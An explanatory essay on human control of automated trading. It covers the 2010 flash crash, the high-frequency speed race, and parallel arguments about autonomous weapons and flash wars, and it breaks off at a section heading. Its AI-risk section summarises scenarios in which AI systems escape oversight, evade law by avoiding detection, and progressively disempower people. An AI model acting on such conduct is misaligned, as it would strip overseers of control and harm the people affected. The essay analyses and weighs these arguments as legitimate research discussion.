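# Human Control of Financial Regulation When Trading Runs at Machine Speed

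## How automated trading works and where people sit in it

In automated trading, a computer program works out which financial instruments to buy or sell, when and at what price, and sends the order without a person approving it. In high-frequency trading, the fastest kind, profit depends on reacting within milliseconds (thousandths of a second) or microseconds (millionths). Firms trade this way in shares and in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something on a later date at an agreed price. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees shares and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures.

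People disagree about whether humans can still control such markets. Some argue that competition on speed pushes people out of decisions, in finance as in war. Among those who want to keep control, some would set limits in advance and let machines enforce them, some would slow trading down, and some would give supervisors machines of their own.

Over about two decades, brokers went from shouting orders across a trading floor to clicking on prices on a screen, and then to letting programs decide what to trade. According to the Chicago Fed's *How Do Broker-Dealers/Futures Commission Merchants Control the Risks of High Speed*, smaller price steps in US shares helped drive the move to programs, because they brought more trades and more market data than human traders could absorb. The CFTC's *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* contrasts older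 markets, where traders started, communicated and executed orders themselves, with newer ones, where software generates the orders, checks their risk, transmits them and matches buyers with sellers. In *Comments on the Cybersecurity Roundtable*, a submission to the SEC, Lin (2014) called the result "cyborg finance", part human and part machine, and warned that a firm or market could become "too fast to save".

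### The path of an order

An order starts in a trading algorithm, a program that uses prices and other data to calculate whether to buy, sell, or change or cancel an earlier order. Before the order leaves the firm, it must pass pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks that can reject it. In a letter to China's securities regulator, the futures industry's trade association described two of these controls (FIA, 2015). A maximum order size blocks orders entered by mistake that are large enough to disrupt the market. A maximum intraday position limits how much a trader can accumulate in a day. The trading firm or its clearing firm, which guarantees its trades, usually sets the position limit. The exchange can also set the limit on order size.

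Many traders reach the market through a broker, which adds its own checks. These depend on how much the broker knows about the client. FIA's *Order Handling for Executing Brokers* (2019) explains that an execution-only broker can seldom judge whether a client is creditworthy, so it concentrates on position limits and on "fat finger" limits, which catch typing errors. A full-service broker also sets credit limits.

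The trading venue, the exchange or similar system where orders meet, then runs further checks. *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (2010) describes those at CME Group, which Duffy chaired and which owns the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Its system rejects bids far above the going price and offers far below it. It also adds a worst acceptable price to orders that arrive without one, so that they cannot trade at an absurd price when there are few orders to trade against.

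An order that gets through all this reaches the matching engine, the computer that keeps the venue's order book, a running list of unfilled buy and sell orders. One example is the book for the CME's E-mini S&P 500 future. Each contract is worth $50 times the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and its price moves in steps of a quarter of a point, or $12.50. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that orders at better prices trade first, and that among orders at the same price, the earliest to arrive trades first. Everyone can see the quantities waiting at the ten nearest price steps on each side, but not who placed the orders.

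Suppose buyers are waiting for 50 contracts at 1,100.00 and another 60 at 1,099.75, while the lowest offer to sell is at 1,100.25. A trader sends a market order, an instruction to trade at once at the best price available, to sell 10 contracts. The engine fills it at 1,100.00 against the oldest buy order at that price. A market order to sell 100 instead would use up all 50 contracts at 1,100.00 and take the other 50 at 1,099.75, and the price would fall. When few buy orders remain, a modest sale can move the price a long way. A limit order, by contrast, sets the worst price its sender will accept and waits in the book if nobody will trade at that price. A stop order stays inactive until the price reaches a chosen level. Investors use stop orders to cap their losses, but in a falling market one stop order can push the price down to the level that triggers the next.

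Many of the waiting orders come from market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell. In the example, a market maker who buys at 1,100.00 and sells at 1,100.25 earns $12.50 a contract. In return, other traders can deal immediately instead of waiting for someone who wants the opposite trade. The risk is that the price falls before the market maker sells what it bought. Market makers therefore keep their holdings small and revise their quotes constantly. A faster trader can profit from an out-of-date quote, a practice called latency arbitrage, which is one reason firms race for speed. Some market makers in shares have a formal duty to keep quoting, but Kirilenko and colleagues point out that nobody in the E-mini had one.

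No person handles the order anywhere along this path. People write the algorithm, choose the limits, switch the system on and watch it.

### Reaction times and two kinds of loop

Human reaction time limits how quickly a person watching the market can respond. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, define simple reaction time as the minimal time a person needs to respond to a stimulus. Francis Galton recorded times below 190 milliseconds in young subjects in the nineteenth century. Recent large studies have found slower times, partly because of delays in the test equipment. Healthy volunteers in *Long-term effects of mild traumatic brain injuries to oculomotor tracking performances* had a median reaction time of 250 milliseconds to a visual signal and 209 to a sound. The best a person can do is therefore about a fifth of a second, or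 200,000 microseconds. Trading already ran in microseconds when the CFTC and SEC published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

These experiments also make people look faster than they would be when trading, because the subject knows what signal to expect and has only one thing to do. A trader who sees a price collapse needs minutes to work out whether the data are wrong, whether there is news, and what the firm already holds.

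Three terms describe how much control a person keeps over an automated system. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, for instance with a kill switch that cancels open orders and blocks new ones. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no person can intervene in time. Which term applies depends on what counts as an action. A fund manager who approves a program to sell shares over an afternoon is in the loop for the sale as a whole, but at best on the loop for the thousands of small orders that carry it out.

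It matters just as much whose loop is meant. In the firm's loop, a person or program decides on a trade, sends it and reacts to the result. In the supervisor's loop, an authority detects trouble, halts trading, investigates, and writes or enforces rules. People can be absent from one loop and present in the other, so evidence that they have left the firm's loop does not show that they have left the supervisor's. A trading firm may leave every order to software while officials later examine those orders by hand, and an automatic halt can stop a market in which human traders are still deciding what to do. Trading venues belong partly to both loops, because they match trades as businesses and also carry out halts and cancellations under rules the authorities review.

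| Timescale | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Microseconds to milliseconds | Algorithms send and cancel orders; controls check them; the venue matches them | Machines |
| About a fifth of a second | A prepared person can press a button in response to an expected signal | People, at their physical limit |
| Seconds | Venues pause trading in a contract and reopen it | Machines, on settings that people chose |
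| Minutes | Traders and risk managers judge whether to go on trading | People in firms |
| Hours | Exchange officials decide which trades to cancel | People at venues |
| Weeks to months | Officials collect data, reconstruct events and publish findings | People in public authorities, using computers |
| Months to years | Authorities change rules and prosecutors bring cases | People |

People control almost everything at the slow end of this time scale and nothing at the fast end. The dispute is about the seconds and minutes in between, when a machine can do a great deal of damage while a person is only starting to understand it.

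### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash, on one afternoon in 2010, involved every one of these timescales, which is why nearly everyone who writes about control of fast markets cites it. Chesterman (2020), in *Move Fast and Break Things*, takes it as proof that automated systems "can move faster than humans can control". Defenders of automatic limits also cite it, because an automatic limit ended the fall in the futures market.

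The standard account of the flash crash is the joint report by CFTC and SEC staff. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) carries an edited summary of it. Kirilenko and colleagues examined the exchange's record of every E-mini transaction on the day of the crash and the three days before. The two accounts agree closely but are not independent, because the joint report drew in part on an early version of the academic study, and all four of the study's researchers had worked for the CFTC as staff or contractors.

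**Before 2:32 p.m. (Eastern time).** Worry about Greek government debt had unsettled markets since the morning. By 2:30 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, was down about 2.5%, and the value of buy orders waiting in the E-mini book had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

**At 2:32**, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned against a fall. People decided to sell and chose how to do it. They could have negotiated the sale privately through an intermediary or entered the orders by hand, but they chose an algorithm that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In an earlier sale of similar size, the fund had combined manual trading with algorithms that accounted for price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more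 than five hours to sell. This sale took about 20 minutes.

**2:32 to 2:41.** High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. So were firms that bought futures and immediately sold the matching shares, which carried the selling pressure into the stock market. The high-frequency traders had little capacity to hold what they bought. Kirilenko and colleagues classed 16 of the more than 15,000 accounts active in the E-mini over the four days as high-frequency traders, because they traded most often and ended each day with almost no net position. Together with a larger group of slower market makers, these accounts never held more than 6,000 contracts net, while the fund was selling more than twelve times that number.

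Between 2:41 and 2:45, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of the roughly 3,300 contracts they had built up. They traded nearly 140,000 contracts in the same period, a third of all volume, but much of this trading made no lasting change to their holdings. The fund's algorithm responded only to volume. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it was set to sell 4,500 in the next, whether those 50,000 had gone to buyers who intended to hold them or had circulated among fast traders. It therefore sold faster as trading increased, though buyers had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier orders. The E-mini fell about 3% during those four minutes.

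Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders bought and resold contracts to one another because they lacked other buyers. In those 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Staff at the two agencies called this a "hot-potato" effect. Buy-side depth in the order book fell to less than 1% of its morning level, and the price dropped another 1.7%.

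The last part of the fall was the fastest. By Duffy's account, the price fell 12.75 points in about 500 milliseconds as several participants sold a total of 1,100 contracts. A stop order for 150 contracts was triggered at 1,062, further stops took the price to 1,059, and another stop order for 150 pushed it to 1,056, where more stop orders were waiting. Someone who noticed the first of these sales would have had time for perhaps two simple reactions before the last.

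At 2:45:28 p.m., the CME's system halted the E-mini for five seconds. An automatic function called Stop Logic stops matching orders when stop orders are about to trade outside a permitted range, which for the E-mini was six points either way. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the halt, and an automatic auction then sets the reopening price. People had chosen the six points and the five seconds beforehand, but no one at the exchange decided to halt the market that afternoon. The same function had already gone off several times in the autumn of 2008.

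Trading resumed at 2:45:33 at a price of 1,056.75, and within three minutes the price had risen more than 40 points. The fund's algorithm kept selling through the recovery until about 2:51. It ran for nearly 20 minutes in all, long enough for someone at the fund to have stepped in. If anyone was watching, the fund's staff were therefore on the loop for the sale as a whole.

The sequence suggests that the pause worked, and both Duffy and the agencies' staff credited it. But Duffy spoke for the company that ran the pause, and a single episode cannot show whether the pause drew buyers in or the price had already fallen far enough to attract them anyway. Five seconds is too short for most human judgments, so other algorithms probably supplied much of the first new buying.

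Individual shares took longer to recover, and people were more involved. At about 2:45 the automated systems of many market makers and similar firms stopped trading because prices had moved past thresholds the firms had set. The pauses were meant to let traders and risk managers assess the market before they approved a restart. They had to consider whether the prices were real, how much they had lost and whether their computers could cope. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many firms offered to trade fewer shares or widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others went back to manual trading, but volume had risen almost tenfold, so they could follow only some of their usual shares.

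Each firm's caution was reasonable, but together their withdrawals emptied the order books. Orders to sell at any price were matched with "stub quotes", which are offers to buy at a cent or sell at $100,000 that market makers post to meet a duty to quote and never expect to trade on. Shares in the consulting company Accenture, which had opened above $40, traded at one cent at 2:47:54. The Dow reached its low at about the same time, 9.16% below the previous day's close, then regained 543 points in about 90 seconds.

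The New York Stock Exchange had a mechanism meant to bring people in at such moments. When a share's price moved too far, the exchange switched from automatic matching to a slower manual auction, in which a designated market maker looked for more buyers. Other venues had no such rule and kept trading the same shares at full speed. Duffy argued that orders bypassed the New York exchange and went to venues with fewer buyers. Schapiro (2010) reported both this view and the opposite one, that the auctions had attracted buyers, in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*. Testifying as chairman of the SEC, Schapiro left the matter open.

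*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), an earlier draft of the same study, concluded that the fast traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by the way they responded to the selling. The published version adds that their pattern of trading stayed the same as prices fell, while that of the slower market makers changed. On this evidence, the fast algorithms kept to a routine that suited an ordinary day rather than malfunctioning, and no one changed that routine during the crash.

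By about 3:00 p.m. most shares were back at sensible prices, but more than 20,000 trades had gone through at prices 60% or more away from those of 2:40. After the market closed, officials of the stock exchanges and of FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, agreed to cancel all of these trades, in 326 securities by Schapiro's count. An investor who had sold at 55% below the 2:40 price got nothing back, because the trade fell short of the 60% threshold. The CME cancelled no trades. Firms told investigators that they had held back that afternoon partly because they could not tell which trades would stand. If a firm bought shares and resold them, and the purchase was then cancelled, it could be left having sold shares it no longer owned.

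The public authorities took no part in stopping the fall. The market-wide circuit breaker, which halts all trading after a very large drop, would have triggered at that time of day only after a fall of 20%. Chesterman recounts that the Treasury Secretary was hurriedly briefing the President while prices were moving.

Supervisors began their work afterwards and moved much more slowly than the market. Between 2:00 and 3:00 p.m. there had been more than 17 million trades in listed shares, and the two agencies' staff admitted that the methods for collecting data from firms and venues were "neither standardized nor fully automated". Their preliminary findings came out after twelve days (SEC, 2010). On 10 June the SEC approved a first set of five-minute pauses for individual shares, before anyone had fully explained what had happened. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates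 the final findings to 30 September 2010 and the advisory committee's recommendations to 18 February 2011. It was 2015 before prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader whom they accused of manipulating the E-mini that day.

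## The case that competition removes people from trading decisions

By May 2010 trading firms had left their fastest trading to machines, though no authority had told them to. One explanation is that competition forced them to do so, and would now stop them if they tried to return those decisions to people. The argument has five premises.

1. In some kinds of trade, whoever acts first takes the whole reward.
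2. Human review costs time: a fifth of a second at the very least, and minutes if the reviewer has to think.
3. A firm that keeps a person in the loop therefore loses these trades to firms that do not.
4. A firm that goes on losing trades either drops the review or leaves the business.
5. A firm cannot change this by holding back alone, and rivals have no dependable way of agreeing to hold back together.

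Human review therefore shrinks, even if every firm would prefer to keep it.

The argument holds even if machines judge worse than people do, as long as they act sooner and still make money on average. It also holds for firms run by cautious people, since they lose the same trades if their caution slows them down. But it covers only trades whose profit depends on being first. A pension fund that buys shares over a week loses little if someone takes ten minutes to approve the plan.

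### Racing to hit a stale quote

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, explain why the second-fastest firm can earn nothing in trading, when in most businesses it would still earn something. A venue handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. When news makes a market maker's quote out of date, or stale, the market maker sends a message to cancel it. At the same moment, every fast rival, which economists call a sniper, sends an order to trade at the old price. Nobody has better information, because they all saw the news at the same time. The venue must still put one message first, and the market maker has sent one while its rivals have sent many.

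A small example shows how the model works. The letters below are simpler than the original ones, and the numbers are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| a | Investors who arrive to buy or sell one share, for reasons of their own | 100 a minute |
| b | Jumps in the share's value | 20 a minute |
| J | Size of a jump | 6 cents |
| c | What it costs a firm to be fast | 10 cents a minute |
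| s | Spread, the gap between the market maker's buying and selling prices | To be found |
| N | Number of fast firms: one market maker and N − 1 snipers | To be found |

The market maker's quotes are half a spread above and below the share's value, so each investor pays s/2 to trade. When the value jumps by J, the first sniper to trade gains J − s/2. If the jump is smaller than s/2, there is nothing to gain. Let G be the average gain per jump, with these small jumps counted as zero. The firms are then racing for b × G a minute. Every jump in the example is 6 cents, so G is 6 − s/2.

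All N firms are equally fast, and each wins one race in N. A sniper therefore earns b × G / N. The market maker collects a × s/2 from investors but loses every race that a sniper wins, which costs it b × G × (N − 1)/N. Any fast firm can take either role, so the two roles must pay the same. Setting them equal gives the condition for the spread:

a × s/2 = b × G

Investors' payments exactly cover what the stale quotes would lose if snipers won every race. The second condition fixes the number of fast firms. New ones join as long as a share of the prize is worth more than the cost of speed, and stop when the two are equal:

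b × G / N = c

With the example's numbers, the first condition is 100 × s/2 = 20 × (6 − s/2), which gives a spread of 2 cents. Each jump yields 5 cents, so the prize is 100 cents a minute. Speed costs each firm 10 cents a minute, so ten firms enter. Investors pay a dollar a minute to trade, the ten firms together spend a dollar a minute on speed, and no firm makes a profit.

Cheaper technology does not end the race. If c fell to 5 cents, twenty firms would enter and together they would still spend a dollar. Faster technology does not end it either, because neither condition depends on the fast firms' speed. If all ten replaced their cables with quicker ones, each would still win a tenth of the races and collect the same prize, only sooner.

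The trap is easiest to see with two firms and a spread fixed at 2 cents. The table shows one firm's profit in cents per minute, after the cost of any speed it buys.

| | Rival stays slow | Rival buys speed |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays slow | 50 | 0 |
| Firm buys speed | 90 | 40 |

Two equally fast firms split the prize, whichever of them is the market maker. If only one buys speed, it wins every race and keeps 90 cents after costs. A firm is 40 cents better off buying speed whatever its rival does, so both buy it. Each then earns 40 cents instead of the 50 it would have earned if neither had bought speed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves all of them worse off than if they had all chosen the other way. That profit then attracts more firms until none of it is left.

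This supports the fifth premise. Either firm could wish that nobody had bought speed and still lose everything if it alone went without. An agreement not to buy it would have to bind firms that have not yet entered the market, and competition law may forbid rivals from making one.

### What the prices showed

To look for such races, Budish and colleagues compared the E-mini future, which trades in Chicago, with SPY, a fund that tracks the same S&P 500 index and trades on exchanges around New York. Because both follow the same index, their prices nearly move together over a minute or an hour. But in 2011 the correlation between their price changes over one millisecond was about 0.008, which is almost zero. For a few thousandths of a second after one price moves, the other is out of date, and a fast firm can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one.

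Such opportunities arose about 800 times a day on average between 2005 and 2011. The median one lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Over the same years, the median profit stayed near 0.08 index points, or about $4 for each E-mini contract. Competition had shortened the opportunities without reducing the median profit, as the model predicts. How often they arose depended mainly on how much the market was moving. Budish and colleagues put the value of this one pair at roughly $75 million a year, based on what a fast enough firm could have earned from the recorded prices, not what any firm did earn. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, later put the sums at stake in share markets worldwide at about $5 billion a year.

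Firms paid heavily for small gains in speed. In 2010, Spread Networks finished a new cable between Chicago and New York at an estimated cost of $300 million, which cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13.

These figures are good evidence of a race, but they start too late to show that the race drove people out. The 2005 figure of 97 milliseconds was already less than half the time a person needs to press a button in response to an expected signal. No human trader could have won the median race in any year of the data, and the later years show machines beating slower machines.

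### What else the argument needs

In the model, firms spend money on faster connections. They are automated from the outset, so they have no human reviewers to dismiss. The conclusion that people lose control requires several premises that the model does not include.

One assumption behind this case is that control depends on reviewing trades one at a time. If people can keep control by setting limits in advance and letting machines apply them, a firm could drop every human approval and still be under human direction. A limit check takes some time, so some competitive pressure remains. But the check runs at machine speed, and if every firm must run the same one, no firm falls behind its rivals by doing so.

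For competition to remove people from control, it must also affect work outside the speed race, such as testing a program before release or monitoring it during the day. The link here is less direct, because a person monitoring from outside the order's path adds no delay. But a firm that tests for a month uses last month's strategy while its rivals use this month's, and every safety check left in the code slows it a little. Budish and colleagues made a version of this point in a letter to the CFTC, warning that firms give up robustness in their code for speed. They also traced instability to market rules that "implicitly assume that computers and communications are infinitely fast". They were arguing for batch auctions, and their claim about code rests on reasoning rather than measurements of what firms test. That claim is still the best link between the model and the question of control,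 because it concerns how carefully firms build and test their programs as well as how fast their connections are.

An error can bankrupt a firm, so self-interest gives it a reason to keep some human review, even if skipping review would save a millisecond. Competition can weaken that reason only if errors are so rare that firms discount them, or if others bear much of the loss. The second condition is plausible in finance. The Future of Life Institute's *The Financial World of AI* describes firms' choice as simple, since the most advanced systems can keep them in business, while a small glitch could cost investors billions.

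Finally, the argument requires that these races decide enough of what happens in a market that losing control of them means losing control of the market. The flash crash is a reason for caution about this. The high-frequency traders who passed contracts to one another that afternoon fit the argument well, because their business depended on reacting first. The mutual fund that started the selling does not fit, because it was not racing to hit stale quotes. A prisoner's dilemma over milliseconds therefore does not explain why it left the sale to a program, though convenience or cost may.

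### Why supervisors might be no better placed

In the two-firm example, a public authority could solve the whole problem by barring both firms from buying speed. Each would then earn 50 cents instead of 40, and neither would have a reason to complain. A supervisor can impose such a ban on all firms at once, which the firms cannot do themselves. Anyone who thinks competition makes the loss of human control inevitable therefore has to explain why supervisors would fail to use that power.

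One explanation is that trading can move. If one country required firms to keep a person in the loop, firms could take their business to a country that did not, and the jobs and tax revenue would go with it. Like the firms, the authorities might each prefer strict rules everywhere, but none wants to be the only strict one. Trading venues may face the same pressure within one country. For example, it remains disputed whether the New York Stock Exchange's slower auctions drove orders elsewhere during the flash crash. The strength of this pressure must depend on the product. Traders want to be where other traders are, so a venue with most of the buyers and sellers can impose some delay without losing them, while a small venue cannot.

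The other explanation is that slow oversight comes too late, as the long investigation of the flash crash suggests. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who studies automated trading, told the Future of Life Institute that agencies such as the SEC are "really outgunned as far as the technology goes", since they lack the expertise and infrastructure to keep up. This failure differs from the flight of business because a slow regulator does not lose customers to a faster one. It falls behind because firms earn money by being quick and it does not, and a legislature could narrow the gap with a larger budget. Delay also matters less when regulators write rules than when they step in to rescue a market, because a venue that has built a rule into its systems can apply it in a microsecond, even if the rule took a year to write.

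Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, argues in *Driverless Finance* (2020) that authorities have a limited time in which to shape a new financial technology. Once a product has an established market, its makers have the influence to resist rules, and officials hesitate to upset market expectations. It is also much easier to influence a system during development than to alter one already in use. Competition shortens the time available. Large banks and other established institutions adopt algorithms to stay competitive, and a new business can grow from too small to notice to too big to fail before anyone has seen how it performs in a crisis.

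Allen's second concern is machine learning. Older trading algorithms follow rules that programmers wrote, while machine-learning systems derive their rules from data. This makes it hard to predict what they will do in a situation they have rarely encountered, such as a financial crisis, and hard to explain afterwards why they did it. She accepts that most high-frequency trading still ran on older programs and that preparing data for the newer ones took significant human effort, so this part of her case was about where trading was heading.

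She therefore argues that authorities should try to prevent serious harm even when they cannot say what form it will take or how likely it is, and should presume that such precautions are worthwhile. She thinks firms probably cannot prove that an algorithm is safe, so she does not ask them to. Instead, she proposes that regulators supervise how firms develop their algorithms, require every financial algorithm to allow for rare disasters, and perhaps approve algorithms before use, which would at least slow the growth of complexity. Her later book, also called *Driverless Finance*, makes the same case at length.

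Some legal scholars would instead have regulators wait until a new business has failed, because the failure shows what needs fixing. They can cite the Financial Stability Board, an international group of regulators, which in 2017 found no compelling risks to stability from the new financial technologies. Precaution also has drawbacks, which Allen largely sets aside because, she says, her article is meant to counter praise of these technologies rather than give an even-handed account. She describes high-frequency trading as making trading cheaper and easier in normal times, and a presumption in favour of caution does not settle how much of that benefit an official should give up.

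Which side is right depends on the size of the first failure. So far, people have been able to learn from the failures of high-frequency trading without great harm. Besides the crash of 2010, Allen herself lists one in US government bonds in October 2014 and many tiny ones in single shares. Waiting worked well enough in these cases, but it would work badly if the first large failure brought down banks because, as she notes, measures taken after a crisis do little to contain it and cause problems of their own.

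### The argument without the finance

Three writers on the risks of AI have made far more general versions of the argument. None of these versions depends on decisions being made in milliseconds, which makes them attractive but also leaves each open to an objection that doesn't apply to the trading model.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes a future in which companies hand their decisions to software because companies that don't do so fall behind. Critch tells several versions of the story. Software replaces managers first in one and engineers first in another. In a third, governments demand detailed reports from the automated companies, but some countries loosen their rules to attract them. Those countries' economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose importance. In every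 version, people lose control and eventually die out. Critch uses "robust agent-agnostic process" to mean a course of events that continues whoever carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person is distracted, the others keep walking and that person catches up, so it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than to hold back a single member. For trading, this means that persuading one firm to keep its reviewers would achieve little, and that the pressure on all firms would have to change.

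The most direct objection is that software which really served its company's owners would warn the board where things were heading, and could help rival companies reach a deal, since the outcome is a disaster for all of them. But the board itself may prevent those conversations. If meetings with its automated chief executive slow the company down, a board under pressure will ask for fewer of them, even while it wishes that other boards would not. The strength of the objection then depends on how much business a company loses by holding the meetings. In a market where quality, price and reputation also count, a company that pauses to consult its owners may lose one per cent of its sales and carry on, but a trading firm that pauses during a race to hit a stale quote loses the whole trade. Critch's stories are plausible only if competition in the wider economy is closer to that race than it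 usually is, or continues long enough for small disadvantages to add up.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, describes the same pressure in terms of evolution. Natural selection requires individuals that vary, traits that carry over to later generations, and some variants that spread more than others. He argues that AI systems meet all three conditions. Trading algorithms illustrate this, since firms run many different ones, copy and adjust those that make money, and drop the rest. Hendrycks expects people to check an AI system's work carefully at first. After months or years with nothing to correct, the checks will look wasteful and "oversight will be removed in the name of efficiency", even without an emergency or ill will.

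Hendrycks also argues that competition affects which kinds of systems survive. A system told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so on average the second will earn more and spread further. He calls traits like the second system's selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with colleagues, defines selfish traits as those that expand AI's influence at people's expense. Under that definition, an AI that helps engineers build more intelligent but less understandable successors has behaved selfishly, regardless of its intent.

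Selection among machines differs from natural selection, though, because people do the selecting. A dog breeder also works with variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction, but gets gentle dogs by choosing gentle parents. If clearing firms refuse to guarantee trades from an algorithm that exceeds its limits, or courts fine its owner more than it earned, the lawful version spreads. Hendrycks allows for this, and proposes both constraints on AI systems and institutions that reward cooperation. His argument establishes that the result depends on what people reward, but it cannot show by itself that profit will outweigh everything else they care about, especially in an industry where a supervisor can take away a firm's licence.

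*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who will carry out orders. As AI takes over this work, people lose the influence that came with being needed. They lose it across the economy, politics and culture at once, so weakness in one makes it harder to repair the others. This can happen without any AI system seizing power. Trading floors face a smaller version of this loss. A trader told to do something reckless could refuse, report it, or at least remember it when an investigator called. Replacing the trader with a program removes this informal check, which the firm never listed among its controls.

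The reply is that people can have influence without being needed. Most people whose pensions depend on the stock market have never placed an order, and they receive their returns because the law makes them the owners. Machines could take over all of the trading without changing that legal claim. Ownership does give people influence over institutions that no longer need their work, and Kulveit and colleagues' account is weakest where ownership rights are strong. But an owner who has been cheated still needs a court or a supervisor that can work out what happened.

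## The same argument about weapons

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves once a person has switched them on. He fears that competition will push people out of military decisions much as it did in high-frequency trading. In an interview with the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Scharre said that senior US officers want to keep humans in the loop because they know machines make mistakes. They may still have to speed up if an enemy does. He quoted Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" whose decisions were bad but faster.

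Chinese military academics speculate about a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions, according to CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), which summarises an essay by Scharre. (CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is the Washington think tank where he works.) Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a survey of Chinese military writing on AI, cites Chen Hanghui of the army's command college, who expected commanders to hand most decisions to machines. But these are academics' forecasts, and in 2018 China unexpectedly supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons, as Price, Walker and Wiley note in *The Machine Beneath* (2018). Scharre thinks the tipping point may be several decades away.

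A trading firm soon finds out when it is losing races, but an army may go decades without fighting an equal, so it has to guess how fast its next opponent will be. It cannot easily check, because two identical drones may carry different software, one version waiting for an operator's approval and the other not. Fear can therefore drive this race before anyone has gained anything from speed. Scharre wrote in *Army of None* that the main reason for building fully autonomous weapons seemed to be the assumption that others might, and he warned that this could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy" (quoted in Klare's 2018 review of the book).

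### How a flash war might start

Scharre's "flash war" is a conflict in which automated forces escalate against each other faster than people can stop them, as algorithms did in the flash crash. Suppose two navies patrol the same strait with uncrewed boats. Each has programmed its boats to move closer when the other side's boats approach, to jam any radar that locks on to them, and to return fire. Each rule looked sensible to the officers who approved it. Then one boat swerves to avoid a fishing vessel. The nearest boat on the other side registers this as an approach and closes in. A radar locks on, jamming starts, and a boat fires in response to what its software classifies as an attack.

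A flash war requires machines that respond quickly and with more force than they receive. Suppose each side answers an attack with *r* times the force it has just suffered. After *n* answers, the force is *rⁿ* times what it was at the start. If *r* is 1.2, twenty answers multiply the force by 38, and if *r* is 0.8, they reduce it to about 1%. Speed determines only how long the twenty answers take. Leaders have twenty minutes to telephone each other if the answers come once a minute, but two seconds if they come ten times a second.

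People could, in principle, choose a low *r* in advance. But Scharre points out that a military can test its own systems thoroughly and still not know how they will interact with an enemy's. Trading firms have more opportunity to learn this, because they encounter one another's algorithms every day.

Price and colleagues, three US officers, imagined a flash war in which no machine has permission to fire. In their story, set in 2024, a Vietnamese fishing boat sinks a Chinese vessel in the South China Sea at 4:35 a.m. A Chinese AI system automatically raises the readiness of supply, cyber and space forces, and an American system warns that China may be about to attack. At 5:15 US leaders approve a show of force. The Chinese system classifies this as preparation for a strike and recommends striking first, and Chinese leaders approve the recommendation at 5:20. By 6:24 the two countries have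 fought a limited nuclear war and millions are dead.

The story is fiction and isn't evidence that such a war is likely, but it shows how people could lose control while formally in the loop. Its leaders approve every strike and have minutes rather than milliseconds to think. Banning machines from firing by themselves would not have helped them. They needed more time, or a way to learn that the other side was reacting to their own precautions.

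### Weapons that already have an automatic mode

Navies and armies have used machines that can fire without approval since at least the 1980s. In a 2018 talk at the Carnegie Council, Scharre described three American ones: the Phalanx gun, which protects ships from missiles; the Patriot air-defence system; and Aegis, which combines a warship's radars, computers and missiles. At least 30 countries had such systems. A person usually approves each shot, but the crew can switch to an automatic mode when too many missiles arrive at once. Klare explains that in the Aegis version, called "auto-special", operators can still abort a strike, which puts them on the loop.

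These modes exist because a crew may have very little time to respond. A missile flying at 300 metres a second and first seen 30 kilometres away arrives in 100 seconds. At three times that speed it arrives in 33 seconds, and a crew may face several at once. The first premise of the trading argument holds almost exactly here, because a defender who fires too late gains nothing.

Attack is different. In the 1980s the US Navy had a version of the Tomahawk missile that could fly over the horizon and hunt for Soviet ships by itself, but it withdrew the missile in the 1990s. People familiar with the missile told Scharre that they had struggled to see when they would use it, because a ship carried only a few of these expensive missiles and had little reason to fire one without knowing where the enemy was. Scharre thinks drones may make this kind of search more practical, because a drone that finds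 nothing can return. Israel's Harpy drone already searches for enemy radars for up to two and a half hours and attacks those it finds.

Scharre also describes a pressure toward autonomous attacks that has little to do with reaction time. Most armed drones depend on a radio link to an operator, which an enemy can jam. Designers must decide in advance whether a drone that loses its link flies home, keeps watching or attacks without permission. An army might choose the last option without any race for speed, even if its enemy made every decision by hand. The mutual fund in the flash crash likewise left its sale to a program for its own reasons.

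### Two failures with people present

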